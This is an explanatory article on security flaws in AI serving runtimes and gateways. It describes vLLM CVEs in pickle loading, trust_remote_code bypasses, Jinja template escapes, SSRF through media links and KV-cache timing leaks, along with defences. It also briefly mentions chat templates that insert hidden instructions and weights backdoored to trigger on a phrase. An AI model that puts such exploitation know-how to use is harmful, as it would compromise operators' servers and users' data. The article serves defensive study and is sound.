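# Security of AI model-serving runtimes and API gateways

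## How a model is served and where outside data enters

A serving runtime is software that loads a trained machine-learning model onto accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and runs it to answer requests. Well-known examples are vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's Triton and llama.cpp. An AI gateway, such as LiteLLM, is a proxy between applications and models that checks who is calling, picks the model that will answer, enforces budgets and keeps logs. A company that runs a chatbot on its own hardware commonly has both, and together they handle its users' prompts, the answers, the model itself and the credentials for paid outside services.

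Model-serving runtimes and API gateways have the usual weaknesses of network software. They also have some of their own, because model files can contain code, customers may share stored results, and one request can take thousands of times as much computation as another. A small deployment is enough to show where these weaknesses occur.

### One chat request

The reference deployment has a LiteLLM gateway in front of one copy of vLLM, which serves an openly downloadable language model on a machine with two GPUs. Going by vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, that machine runs four processes: an API server, an engine core and one worker for each GPU. This layout is typical. AMD's *ATOM architecture guide* describes an engine that follows vLLM's design, and mstar's *Architecture* page describes a Stanford runtime with much the same parts.

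A user types a question into a support application. The application sends the gateway an HTTP request whose body contains the model name, the conversation so far and settings such as the maximum answer length. A header carries a virtual key, a credential that the gateway issued to this application. The gateway looks up the key, checks that its owner may use the model and has budget left, and chooses a destination. For a model at a commercial provider, the gateway would replace the virtual key with its provider key, the secret that identifies which account the provider should bill. In this example, it forwards the request to vLLM.

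vLLM's API server is the front end of the runtime. It parses the request and, if the user attached a picture by web address, downloads the picture. It applies the chat template, a text pattern supplied with the model that marks which words came from the user and which from the operator. Then it cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model handles as numbers, and sends them to the engine core through a socket of ZeroMQ (ZMQ), a messaging library.

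The engine core contains the scheduler, which decides at every step what the GPUs work on next. A GPU can process many requests together in little more time than it takes to process one, so the scheduler groups them into a batch. Under continuous batching, new requests join and finished ones leave at each step. Requests from unrelated users therefore share a queue, a GPU and its memory.

Each of the two workers holds about half of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and the two exchange partial results as they compute. They first process the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. In the next phase, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the workers store intermediate results for those tokens in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. *BlockJack*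 (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the runtime divides the cache into blocks that each cover a fixed number of token positions. For each request, the runtime keeps a table that maps the request's token positions to physical blocks in GPU memory. Keeping two users' conversations separate depends on that table being correct.

Prefix caching and disaggregated serving both matter for security. With prefix caching, a prompt that starts with the same text as an earlier one reuses that prompt's KV cache blocks, so its answer starts sooner. Disaggregated serving runs prefill and decode on separate workers, so the KV cache has to cross the network.

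As tokens come back from the workers, the API server turns them into text and streams the text through the gateway to the user. The gateway counts the tokens and charges them to the virtual key.

### How a new copy starts

When traffic rises and users begin to wait, an autoscaler adds copies of the service, called replicas. It compares a measure of load, such as the number of queued requests, with a target, and removes replicas when load falls. It usually does this through Kubernetes, an open-source system that places software containers on machines and restarts them when they fail. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, found that 66% of organizations hosting generative AI models use Kubernetes.

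Kubernetes finds a machine with two free GPUs, downloads the container image that holds vLLM and gives the new process its settings and secrets, often as environment variables. One secret may be an access token for Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. vLLM then fetches the model's weights, configuration file, tokenizer and chat template, along with Python code for some models.

The size of a model's weights affects how they are loaded. vLLM's documentation gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes, or about 50 gigabytes per GPU when split across 16 GPUs. vLLM divides the weights while it builds the model so that each worker loads only its share. Operators who want faster starts keep model files on shared storage, and the runtime saves compiled GPU code for reuse. An attacker could plant a file in either place. According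 to vLLM's *Security* guide, the runtime loads its caches without cryptographic checks, and some of the formats can run code. The guide assumes that nobody untrusted can write to the cache directories.

The last step is the readiness check. Kubernetes probes the replica and sends it traffic only if the probe succeeds. By default, Triton reports that it is ready only when all selected models have loaded, a setting that NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* recommends. The check confirms only that loading finished, so a replica with a tampered model would also pass. Before the first user request, the replica has already taken in an image, secrets, model files and perhaps a cache.

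### The vocabulary of flaws

Deserialization means turning received bytes back into program objects. It is fairly safe with a format such as JSON, which can only describe data. Python's pickle format can also specify functions for the receiving program to call, so the sender can choose code to run on the receiving machine. An attacker's ability to run chosen commands on a machine over the network is called remote code execution. On a GPU server, those commands have the privileges of the runtime, which can read the model, the prompts in memory and often the secrets in its environment.

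In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses, often one that only the server can reach. The picture link in the chat request can be used for this. If it points to a cloud metadata service, an internal address where a virtual machine can get facts about itself and sometimes temporary credentials, the API server may make a request there that no outsider could make. vLLM's media fetching had this flaw. *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4*, the flaw's entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists databases, internal APIs and other model servers among the possible targets.

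That flaw also has the identifier CVE-2025-6242. A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability, made up of a year and a serial number. Other databases use their own identifiers, such as GHSA at GitHub and PYSEC for Python packages, so one flaw may have several.

Severity usually takes the form of a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical. The formula combines a few judgments about how an attack works and what it damages. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* gives 8.0 to a remote code execution flaw in vLLM's older engine, on these judgments:

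| Question | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? | On an adjacent network |
| How hard is the attack? | Low complexity |
| What access does the attacker need beforehand? | Low privileges |
| Must a victim do anything? | No |
| Does the damage extend beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary? | No |
| How much harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability? | High for all three |

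The same formula gives 8.8 if "adjacent network" is changed to "any network". The score therefore depends on an assumption about where the vulnerable port sits, and only the operator knows whether that assumption holds. The maintainers chose not to fix the flaw because the older engine was already off by default and the fix would have been invasive. They advised using a secure network instead.

High scores are common in this field. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) uses data from more than 1,200 organizations that the security company Orca monitors. The average score across vulnerable AI packages was 8.79, compared with 6.9 in Orca's 2024 report.

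### The entry points

The chat box is only one of the ways into the reference deployment.

| Where outside data enters | Who controls it | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Model files: weights, configuration, tokenizer, template, code | The publisher, and anyone able to write to a stored copy | The worker process, with its files, secrets and network access |
| Request bodies: messages, settings, images, audio | Any caller whom the gateway admits | Parsers and media decoders; GPU time and memory |
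| URLs inside requests | The caller, and the owner of the linked site | The private network as the API server sees it |
| Worker sockets | Any machine that can reach the port | Deserialization code, KV cache data, control of the workers |
| Credentials and headers | The caller | The gateway's key database, provider keys, choice of model or worker |
| Load signals: queue lengths, token counts, metrics | Callers, through the traffic they create; anyone able to alter the measurements | The autoscaler and the hardware bill |
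| Shared caches: KV blocks, processed media, compiled code | Every tenant on the replica; for files, anyone with write access | Traces of other tenants' prompts; code that a later start may load |

Headers are easy to overlook because users never see them. By default, the front end of Dynamo, NVIDIA's system for coordinating many inference workers, accepts headers and request fields that let a client send a request to a particular worker. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* suggests that operators with untrusted clients turn this off. Callers can also affect the autoscaler indirectly, because enough resource-intensive requests will change the load signal it reads.

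### Four attackers

An anonymous network caller has no credentials but can reach some port. If only the gateway is exposed, this attacker can reach its login check and any code that runs before that check. If a worker socket is also exposed, the attacker can bypass the gateway.

The holder of a low-privilege key may be a trial customer, an employee or someone who stole a key from either. This attacker can send any request body the gateway permits, and can test whether the gateway confines the key to its own models and budget. Useful attacks need little knowledge of the server. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attacker who has only public API access and knows nothing about the model's parameters. The attacker aims to slow other users by sending long prompts at coordinated times to a vLLM server with default settings. Under those settings, all requests share one pool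 of KV cache memory with no quota per customer, and the server admits them strictly in order of arrival. Strict quotas or fair queuing weaken the attack.

A model's publisher can get files into a deployment without ever connecting to it, by uploading them and waiting for an operator to load them. Anyone who steals the publisher's account can do the same. NVIDIA advises Dynamo operators to treat models, tokenizers and chat templates as code that runs with the worker's privileges. Triton likewise has no security sandbox for code in its model repository.

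A tenant is one of several customers or teams that share a serving system, and a co-tenant is an attacker among them. The co-tenant holds a valid key, like the trial customer above, but wants other tenants' data. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) formally defines this attacker as a legitimate API user who can send arbitrary requests and measure, to the millisecond, how long the first token of each answer takes. Prefix caching shortens some of those times, which may reveal that another tenant recently sent a similar prompt. The attack can succeed even when every component works as designed.

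### Software for private networks

Much of this software has no access checks on its internal connections, and its developers say so. vLLM's guide describes all communication between machines in a deployment as insecure by default. Part of the reason is that vLLM relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose distributed computation layer has no authorization protocol, for performance reasons. That layer also sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. This trade-off is defensible in a cluster where one team controls every machine, because workers exchange data constantly and checking each exchange would slow every answer.

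Some model servers also rely on other components to protect their endpoints. NVIDIA designed Triton primarily as one service inside a larger system, where a gateway handles authorization and encryption and Triton receives only "trusted, validated requests". OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* states that its model server offers neither access restrictions nor encryption on its endpoints, and directs operators to firewalls and network settings.

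Setting an API key in vLLM does not fully secure a publicly accessible server, because the key protects only endpoints under certain prefixes, chiefly `/v1`. Other endpoints accept requests without a key, including some that run the model, pause it for all users or update its weights. The vLLM developers therefore recommend a reverse proxy, a server placed in front of vLLM that forwards only requests for approved endpoints.

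Careful operators can also end up with exposed services. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* concerns a vLLM service for moving KV cache data between machines, which deserialized messages in a way that allowed remote code execution. vLLM had a setting to restrict the service to a private address, but PyTorch listened on every network interface of the machine regardless.

A private network also doesn't protect against dangerous data inside a permitted request. The malicious picture link passes through the gateway with a valid key, and the fetch then starts from the trusted side. This problem shouldn't be left to an orchestration layer such as llm-d, which routes and scales vLLM on Kubernetes. As the advisory on CVE-2025-6242 correctly points out, an orchestrator cannot easily tell the fetches vLLM makes for its own purposes from those a malicious user provoked. vLLM now has an option that limits media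 downloads to listed domains, but operators have to switch it on. Network isolation is still necessary for the worker sockets, but the runtime must also treat input from authenticated callers as untrusted.

### Self-hosted and managed serving

In self-hosted serving, an organization runs the runtime on machines it owns or rents and must secure every entry point in the table. In managed serving, a provider runs the runtime and sells access through an API, as Microsoft does with Azure OpenAI. The provider secures the worker sockets and patches the runtime, but the customer still has to protect its keys, control its own users, and trust the provider's staff. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to such systems, finds that malicious insiders are a risk under both arrangements, but a greater one in a third party's cloud, where the system's developer cannot know or control who has access.

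A managed service is not always secure by default. Amazon's SageMaker leaves many settings to the customer, and Woo reports that 80% of the organizations using it had all five of the insecure defaults that Orca checks, including root access and direct internet exposure.

Gateways can also be self-hosted or managed. Datadog, a monitoring company, gives LiteLLM as an example of a self-hosted gateway and OpenRouter and Portkey as managed ones. Demand comes from organizations that use several models. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that more than 70% of organizations use three or more. A self-hosted gateway in such an organization holds provider keys for several managed services, so a break-in there affects more than the company's own machines.

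### Which runtimes matter

Self-hosting is widespread. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the cloud-security company Wiz found managed AI services in 81% of the cloud environments it observed during 2025 and self-hosted AI software in 90%. The 90% figure covers more than serving runtimes. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) summarizes it as "self-hosted models", but gives a narrower figure of 63% for organizations that host models themselves.

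vLLM leads other language-model runtimes on most measures. It began in 2023 at a University of California, Berkeley laboratory. Inferact, a company formed around it, was worth $800 million at its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) counted the Python projects on GitHub that import one of five frameworks, excluding inactive, unpopular, single-author and immature projects.

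| Framework | GitHub stars, November 2025 | Projects that import it |
|---|---:|---:|
| vLLM | 56,300 | 1,821 |
| SGLang | 17,200 | 54 |
| FlashInfer | 3,600 | 52 |
| LMDeploy | 6,900 | 45 |
| TensorRT-LLM | 13,200 | 15 |

The count probably overstates vLLM's lead, because a team that runs a runtime as a separate server and calls it over HTTP doesn't need to import anything and may not be counted. The two leaders are much closer in the projects' own hardware figures. vLLM maintainer Tyler Michael Smith, in *Project Update*, reports more than 500,000 GPUs in continuous use, and the SGLang project reports more than 400,000 for its runtime. Neither project explains how it arrived at its number.

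Surveys of developers give yet another ranking. CNCF (2025), working with the research firm SlashData, put NVIDIA Triton, DeepSpeed, TensorFlow Serving and BentoML at the top of its assessment of inference tools. Majidi and colleagues did not count any of these four, several of which also serve models other than language models. Triton is also used outside chatbots. US ATLAS's *Triton Inference Server* documentation describes an installation for particle physicists on a Kubernetes cluster at the University of Chicago.

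Some organizations run one of these programs without having chosen it. Wiz found that 68% of organizations that host models themselves get at least some of them through third-party software, and 18% get all of them that way.

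## Loading a model: files and settings that can run code

When a runtime starts, it reads files supplied by the model's publisher. Some of these files can contain code, and others can determine which code runs. Weight files were long the main concern, but several vLLM flaws reported since late 2025 could be exploited through configuration files, which hold only text and numbers.

### From a repository name to a running model

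Suppose the operator of the reference deployment asks vLLM for `Qwen/Qwen2-7B`, an openly downloadable language model. According to vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face*, vLLM first checks whether the name is a path on the local disk. If it isn't, vLLM treats it as a repository on the Hugging Face Hub and downloads the files unless they are already in the local cache. The name is only data, but it determines whose files the server will read. It also doesn't specify a version. According to *Auto Classes*, in the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library, the default is the `main` branch, whose contents the publisher can change at any time.

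vLLM then reads `config.json`, which describes the model's structure. JSON cannot contain instructions, so any danger comes from what the loader does with the values. The `model_type` field selects a configuration class, a piece of Python code that interprets the rest of the file. vLLM looks for that class in its own list, and then Transformers looks in its list. If neither has it, a field called `auto_map` can name a Python module in the model's repository. Transformers imports that module, and importing a Python module runs it.

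The `architectures` field selects the model class, which is the code that performs the model's calculations. For Qwen2, the value is `Qwen2ForCausalLM`. vLLM's registry matches this value to a class that ships with vLLM, so the publisher's file supplies only settings for code that the vLLM developers wrote. Other models can run through Transformers instead, and according to vLLM's *Supported Models*, this route can also use code from the model's repository.

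vLLM next loads the weights and the tokenizer. Weights come in several formats, some of which can run code. The tokenizer's vocabulary and splitting rules are data, but an unusual tokenizer may come with its own Python class. If operators take the tokenizer from a different repository, they must then trust that repository too. The chat template is a short program in a template language, and it runs each time a user sends a chat message.

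If a well-known model's weights are in a safe format, the chat template is the only code from its publisher that has to run.

### Weight files

PyTorch traditionally saves weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter built into Python. Most of the instructions assemble numbers, strings and lists. One looks up a function by name in any installed module, and another calls that function with arguments taken from the file. PyTorch uses these two instructions to rebuild its tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model's weights. An attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands. The commands run while the file is loading, so inspecting the loaded model can't prevent them.

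PyTorch has a restricted mode, `weights_only`, that accepts only approved functions. vLLM didn't use it for downloaded weights until version 0.7.0, a flaw recorded as CVE-2025-24357. Another flaw, CVE-2025-32434, allowed code execution in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the mode on, and PyTorch 2.6 fixed it. The mode is worth having, but the file format is built to make function calls, so the mode depends on correctly separating harmless calls from harmful ones.

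A safetensors file cannot contain function calls, so a program can read it without running any code the publisher wrote. The file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which is written in JSON and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes these files as faster to load and more secure, so operators lose little by requiring them.

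Safetensors protects only the weights file. The same repository can still contain Python modules or a malicious configuration file or chat template. The weights can also be harmful, because a publisher can train a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and a file format cannot detect that.

The publisher also decides which formats to upload. By default, vLLM tries safetensors first and falls back to PyTorch's pickle-based `.bin` files if the repository has no safetensors version. An attacker can therefore make vLLM load a pickle file by leaving out the safetensors version. Operators can prevent this by setting `--load-format` to `safetensors`, which makes loading fail if that version is missing.

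GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, stores a model's settings, tokenizer, chat template and weights in one file. The weights contain no callable functions, but llama.cpp is written in C++, where a wrong length can make a program write outside the memory it reserved. In CVE-2025-53630, a sum could grow too large for the space that stored it and wrap around to a small number. This integer overflow could make llama.cpp read and write outside a buffer. Under the right conditions, an attacker can turn such an error into code execution.

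Pickle runs code by design, so the remedy is to stop using it for untrusted files. A faulty GGUF reader needs an ordinary bug fix so that it checks every count, length and sum from the file before reserving memory. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed files, helps find missing checks.

### What trust_remote_code permits

New model designs often appear before Transformers or vLLM supports them. In that case, a publisher can put the necessary Python code in the model's repository. The `trust_remote_code` setting, which is off by default, controls whether the loader may run that code. Hugging Face advises users to turn the setting on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read.

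The `auto_map` field connects the configuration file to that code. It has an entry for each role, such as the configuration class or the model class. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows that an entry can name a repository as well as a class. The code may therefore be in a different repository from the model, so a reviewer who reads every file in the model's repository could miss it.

Once an operator turns the setting on, the publisher's code runs with all the privileges of the vLLM process. The setting has no partial option that would, for example, allow a new layer design but forbid network connections. Running this code is the intended behavior, and the operator has accepted the risk. The vLLM flaws matter because code could run even when the operator had refused it.

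### vLLM's incomplete repairs

vLLM's documentation describes custom configuration code as running only when `trust_remote_code` is on. Advisories published from December 2025 onwards showed that this was not always true.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) describes a flaw in all vLLM versions before 0.11.1. The configuration class for one family of Nemotron models, which handle images and text, fetched and ran the code named in the `auto_map` field, even when the caller had explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to false. An attacker could publish a harmless-looking repository whose configuration pointed to malicious code in a second repository.

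That repair left the same omission in the model registry. According to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), the registry imported the code named in a model's `auto_map` entries without checking the setting. This flaw, CVE-2026-22807, was not limited to one model family and affected versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, notes that the code ran at startup, before the server handled any request, and that the attacker needed no API access. Even perfect checks on callers at a gateway would therefore not have prevented the attack.

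CVE-2026-27893 followed in March 2026. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) identifies two model files, for NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5, that set `trust_remote_code` to true when they loaded a component, overriding the operator's choice. One file loaded a vision model this way and the other an image processor. The two earlier fixes did not remove this flaw because they changed other parts of the program. It affected versions 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 and was fixed in 0.18.0.

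A vLLM server's exposure to CVE-2026-4944 depends on whether it ever loads repositories from untrusted publishers. vLLM chooses the model class from the `architectures` field, which the publisher writes, so a malicious publisher can declare a repository with any name to be a NemotronVL or Kimi K2.5 model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes deployments that load these models as the ones mainly at risk, which could falsely reassure operators who use neither.

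Red Hat's entry has a different CVE number, but it almost certainly describes the same flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) reproduces the full record, which lists the same two files, the same hard-coded value and the same two incomplete repairs. The bug-bounty platform huntr reserved this number on March 26, the day NVD received CVE-2026-27893, and published the record two months later. Neither description mentions the other. Someone probably reported the flaw through two channels, as the reporter of a later vLLM flaw openly did.

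The duplicate record, CVE-2026-4944, lists every version up to the latest as affected and names no fixed version, so a vulnerability scanner that relies on it may keep flagging a patched server. NVD confirms that 0.18.0 fixes CVE-2026-27893, so operators can reasonably treat that version as the fix for both CVEs.

CVE-2026-41523 also began with a configuration file that could name code, though it did not involve `trust_remote_code`. The configuration files of some models that classify or rank text specify an activation function, a mathematical operation applied to the model's output. vLLM was supposed to accept only functions from a particular PyTorch package. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50140 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026), it checked this with a Python `assert` statement. Programmers use assertions to catch their own mistakes during development, and Python removes them in optimized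 mode. Without the check, vLLM would import whatever module the file named.

An attack required the operator to load a malicious cross-encoder, a type of model that typically scores two texts together, and to run vLLM in optimized mode. The advisory calls the result arbitrary code execution. In the code it reproduces, however, vLLM imports a module that Python can already find on the server and calls something in it without arguments, so an attacker would also need something harmful to be available there. NVD lists versions before 0.22.0 as affected.

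The suggested fix was to replace the assertion with an ordinary if statement that raises an error, because Python keeps if statements in every mode. Bandit and Ruff, two tools that check Python code automatically, warn about security checks written as assertions, so a routine scan could have found this one.

| Record | What failed | Affected vLLM versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | A configuration class ignored the setting | All before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 |
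| CVE-2026-22807 | The model registry ignored the setting | 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | Two model files set it to true | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-4944 | Almost certainly the same flaw as CVE-2026-27893 | Up to "latest" | None listed; treat as 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-41523 | Optimized mode removed a check on imports | All before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 |

An operator who installed 0.11.1 as soon as it appeared would still have had three of the four flaws.

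### Why the setting keeps failing

Functions pass the value of `trust_remote_code` to one another, and every piece of code that loads a component has to pass it on correctly. New model families bring new files, often with their own image processors or vision models, and a developer writing one of these files can forget the value or replace it. A developer may set it to true because the model won't load otherwise. The vLLM developers fixed the places that researchers had reported, but the same mistake remained in others.

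Hugging Face made a more thorough repair in Diffusers, its library for image-generation models. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the setting could be bypassed in three ways because the check was inside the function that downloads a model. Loading from a local folder skipped the download and therefore the check. When the code came from a second repository, the check examined the first repository's list of files. Version 0.38.0 closed all three routes by moving the check to the function that every dynamically loaded module passes through.

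A central check would have caught CVE-2026-22807, where the registry never confirmed that the code was permitted to run. It might not have caught CVE-2026-27893, because such a check lets the code run if its caller passes "true". The program also needs to keep the operator's choice where model-specific code cannot overwrite it, for example in a process-wide setting that later code can make stricter but never looser.

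Transformers 5.2.0 had a more striking version of the same problem when loading LightGlue, a model that matches points between images, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026). The configuration class read a value for `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded `config.json` and used it when loading a nested part of the model, so a malicious file could itself enable code execution. vLLM and other programs that build on Transformers inherit such a flaw whenever they use the affected part of the library.

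Some routes to code execution bypass the check. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) concerns a configuration field in which Transformers stores its choice of attention implementation, the code for one of the main calculations in a language model. If the field contained the name of a Hub repository, Transformers downloaded a Python package from that repository and imported it. According to Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, the developers had Transformers remove this internal field when saving a configuration file, but it still accepted the field when reading one.

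OSV lists every Transformers version before 5.3.0 as affected by this flaw. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, gives a narrower range of 4.56.0 to 5.2.x and adds that the optional `kernels` package must be installed. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto traced the vulnerable code to the release that introduced it. Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over 27 weeks, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels` in the same period. Downloads don't correspond neatly to machines, and GPU servers are more likely than other systems to have `kernels`, but the 232 million figure still greatly overstates how many installations an attacker could have reached.

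These cases show the limits of a rule about "remote code", because a configuration file can select code through `auto_map`, an attention setting or the name of an activation function, and developers keep adding features that import code named in text. When Positive Technologies published its entry, vLLM's general function for importing an object by name had about 20 callers and did no checking of its own. A safer design would give each field a fixed list of permitted values and reject everything else, including fields the loader does not recognize. This would make new models slower to support, the inconvenience that `trust_remote_code` was meant to avoid.

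### Chat templates

Most publishers write their chat templates in Jinja, a template language with conditions, loops and variables. They distribute the template with the tokenizer or inside the GGUF file.

Jinja was designed for templates written by a website's own developers. In Jinja's ordinary mode, a template expression can follow links between Python objects until it reaches functions that run system commands. llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, ran templates from downloaded GGUF files in this mode, so a malicious model could execute commands on the machine (CVE-2024-34359). Version 0.2.72 switched to Jinja's sandbox, which blocks access to dangerous parts of Python. Transformers also uses a sandbox for chat templates.

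Jinja's sandbox needs to be kept up to date. Templates could escape it through CVE-2024-56326, fixed in Jinja 3.1.5, and CVE-2025-27516, fixed in 3.1.6. A template can also do harm without escaping, for example by using nested loops to occupy a processor for a long time. In vLLM versions from 0.5.1 until the fix in 0.11.0, a caller could exhaust the server's resources this way by sending a template in a request (CVE-2025-61620). A server has little reason to accept templates from its users, and vLLM has a separate setting for operators who want to allow them.

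A hostile template can also change what the model reads. For example, it could add a hidden instruction only when a user mentions a certain product. The sandbox would allow this because templates are meant to add text. Templates are usually short enough for a person to read, so operators can protect themselves by keeping their own reviewed copy and passing it to vLLM explicitly. Changes to the template in the publisher's repository then have no effect.

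### Loading models on request

Some servers can load a new model while running. This helps teams that test many models, but anyone who can use the feature can choose which files the server reads, and model files can run code.

TorchServe, a server that the PyTorch project developed with Amazon, had the best-known failure of this kind. Its management interface could register a model from a web address, and by default it accepted any address. An attacker who could reach the interface could therefore make the server download a malicious package (CVE-2023-43654). TorchServe packages can include Python code that handles requests, so loading the package ran the attacker's code. Version 0.8.2 added only a warning for operators who had kept the permissive default. Version 0.11.1 required an access token and turned off loading through the interface by default.

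TorchServe is now mainly a problem in old installations. The project archived its code repository in August 2025 and plans no more security patches, so organizations that still run TorchServe should replace it.

NVIDIA still maintains Triton, which became part of its Dynamo platform in 2025. By default, Triton loads the models in its repository at startup and refuses requests to load others. An operator can switch to explicit control, which lets clients load and unload models through the API. In this mode, CVE-2023-31036 allowed a load request to contain a path outside the intended folder, which could lead to code execution. NVIDIA fixed the path handling, but a Triton model can still be a Python program, so anyone allowed to add and load models can run code.

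vLLM has a similar feature for LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that specialize a model for a task. It is off by default, and the developers warn against using it in production outside a fully trusted environment. The safest arrangement is to fix the list of models when the server starts and to change it by deploying a new replica. A service whose customers upload their own models cannot do this and has to isolate each customer's loading process.

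### Defences and their limits

The easiest protection is to pin the model to a commit, an exact version identified by a hash of its contents. Hugging Face recommends this for repositories with custom code because the publisher can change a branch after a user has reviewed it. vLLM has separate revision settings for the model, its custom code and its tokenizer, so an operator who pins only the model may still load changed code or a changed tokenizer. Pinning a repository also doesn't fix the contents of other repositories it refers to. In CVE-2026-4372, a pinned configuration file would always have named the same package, but the attacker could have replaced the package's contents later.

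Pinning keeps reviewed files unchanged, so its value depends on the review, and a repository's popularity is no substitute for that review. Pluto Security describes `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, a Hugging Face repository that contained a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It became the top trending repository on the site and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Victims had to run a script themselves to start the program, but a code-execution flaw in the loader would have made that step unnecessary.

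Model signing lets a server check who published a file. The signing tool computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. A server can later recompute the hashes and confirm that the files match what a particular person or organization signed. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for this in 2025. Signing helps against someone who alters a copy on shared storage or a download mirror, provided the server checks the signature immediately before loading.

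A signature shows where a model came from but doesn't show that it is harmless. A malicious publisher can sign a malicious model, and so can an attacker who has taken over a publisher's signing identity. The signature also covers only the files in the manifest. If one of them refers to code in another repository, the loader may fetch unsigned code after a successful check. Operators therefore need a list of publishers they accept as well as a way to verify signatures.

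Hugging Face scans every repository on its Hub for malware but still advises caution with custom models. For pickle files, a scanner typically reads the instructions without executing them and compares the functions they name with a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can evade this check by using a harmful function missing from the list or by making the scanner misread the file. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on the Hub whose pickle data was deliberately broken near the end. The scanner failed on the damaged data, but Python ran the harmful instructions at the beginning before it reached the damage.

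Simpler scans miss malicious code that one repository references in another. In the attack on CVE-2025-66448, the repository that the victim chose contained a pointer to the malicious code, not the code itself. A search of the victim's own programs for `trust_remote_code=True` would also have found nothing. Scanning can catch known and careless attacks with little effort, but a clean result is weak evidence that an unfamiliar model is safe.

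Instead of scanning a pickle file for malicious code, an operator can convert it offline by loading it on a separate machine, writing the tensors to a safetensors file and moving only that file to the server. The conversion machine must be disposable, because opening the original may run the attacker's code. The conversion software can also add flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a Transformers conversion tool that used text from a model checkpoint in Python code without properly validating it, so converting a malicious checkpoint could run the attacker's commands.

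The strongest protection is to assume that some model will eventually run code and leave that code little to steal. A separate job can use the Hub access token to download the files at fixed commits and place them on storage that the runtime can only read. The runtime then starts without the token, cloud credentials or provider keys, under an account with few privileges and no outgoing internet access. Red Hat likewise recommends blocking access to untrusted repositories, which would have interrupted attacks that fetched their code from a second repository during loading. Blocking access would not stop code already in the downloaded files, so the separate job should reject Python files and pickle weights unless someone has approved them.

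A trial run in a sandbox is less reliable than permanent restrictions. Malicious code can wait for a certain date or for real traffic before it acts, so a model that passes an hour-long trial may still contain it. Even under permanent restrictions, code inside the runtime can read prompts and alter answers, because the runtime has to handle both. The code may also be able to send information out through the answers.

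## Handling a request: parsers, media links and error messages

Even a server that loads only trusted models has to read requests from people its operator doesn't know. Before the model computes anything, the API server must turn each request into tokens. It does this using several parsers, which are programs that convert raw bytes into structured data. A malformed input can make a faulty parser crash, reveal information or write to the wrong part of memory.

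### From request body to tokens

vLLM decodes the request's JSON, checks that the fields have the expected types, and fills in the chat template. Pictures and videos can arrive inside the request or through a link, and a decoder expands the compressed files into pixels. Decoders are among the riskiest parsers because they handle complicated formats and many are written in C or C++, with the same risk of memory errors as llama.cpp.

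Some applications send tensors instead of text, for example when they have already converted a prompt into the numbers the model works with. vLLM versions from 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1 did not check these tensors well enough (CVE-2025-62164). A sparse tensor lists only its nonzero values and their positions, and a false position could make vLLM write outside the memory it had reserved, causing a crash or possibly code execution. A sparse tensor also declares its full size, so a few hundred bytes can expand to fill a machine's memory. vLLM now checks the declared size before expanding the tensor.

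A request can also specify the format of the answer, usually with a JSON schema or a regular expression. The runtime compiles this description into a grammar and uses it at each step to exclude tokens that would break the format. The compiler is therefore another parser of the caller's input. In vLLM versions from 0.8.0 up to but not including 0.9.0, one request with a malformed pattern in a tool description could crash the inference worker, which stayed down until someone restarted it (CVE-2025-48944).

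### How an image error helped a video take over vLLM

In February 2026, the vLLM developers disclosed CVE-2026-22778, which let an attacker run commands on a server by sending it a link to a malicious video. The attack combined two flaws, one in an error message and one in a video decoder.

vLLM opens images with Pillow, a Python library also known as PIL. When Pillow cannot identify a file, its error message includes Python's standard description of the object that holds the file's bytes. That description contains the object's memory address, and vLLM passed the whole message back to the caller.

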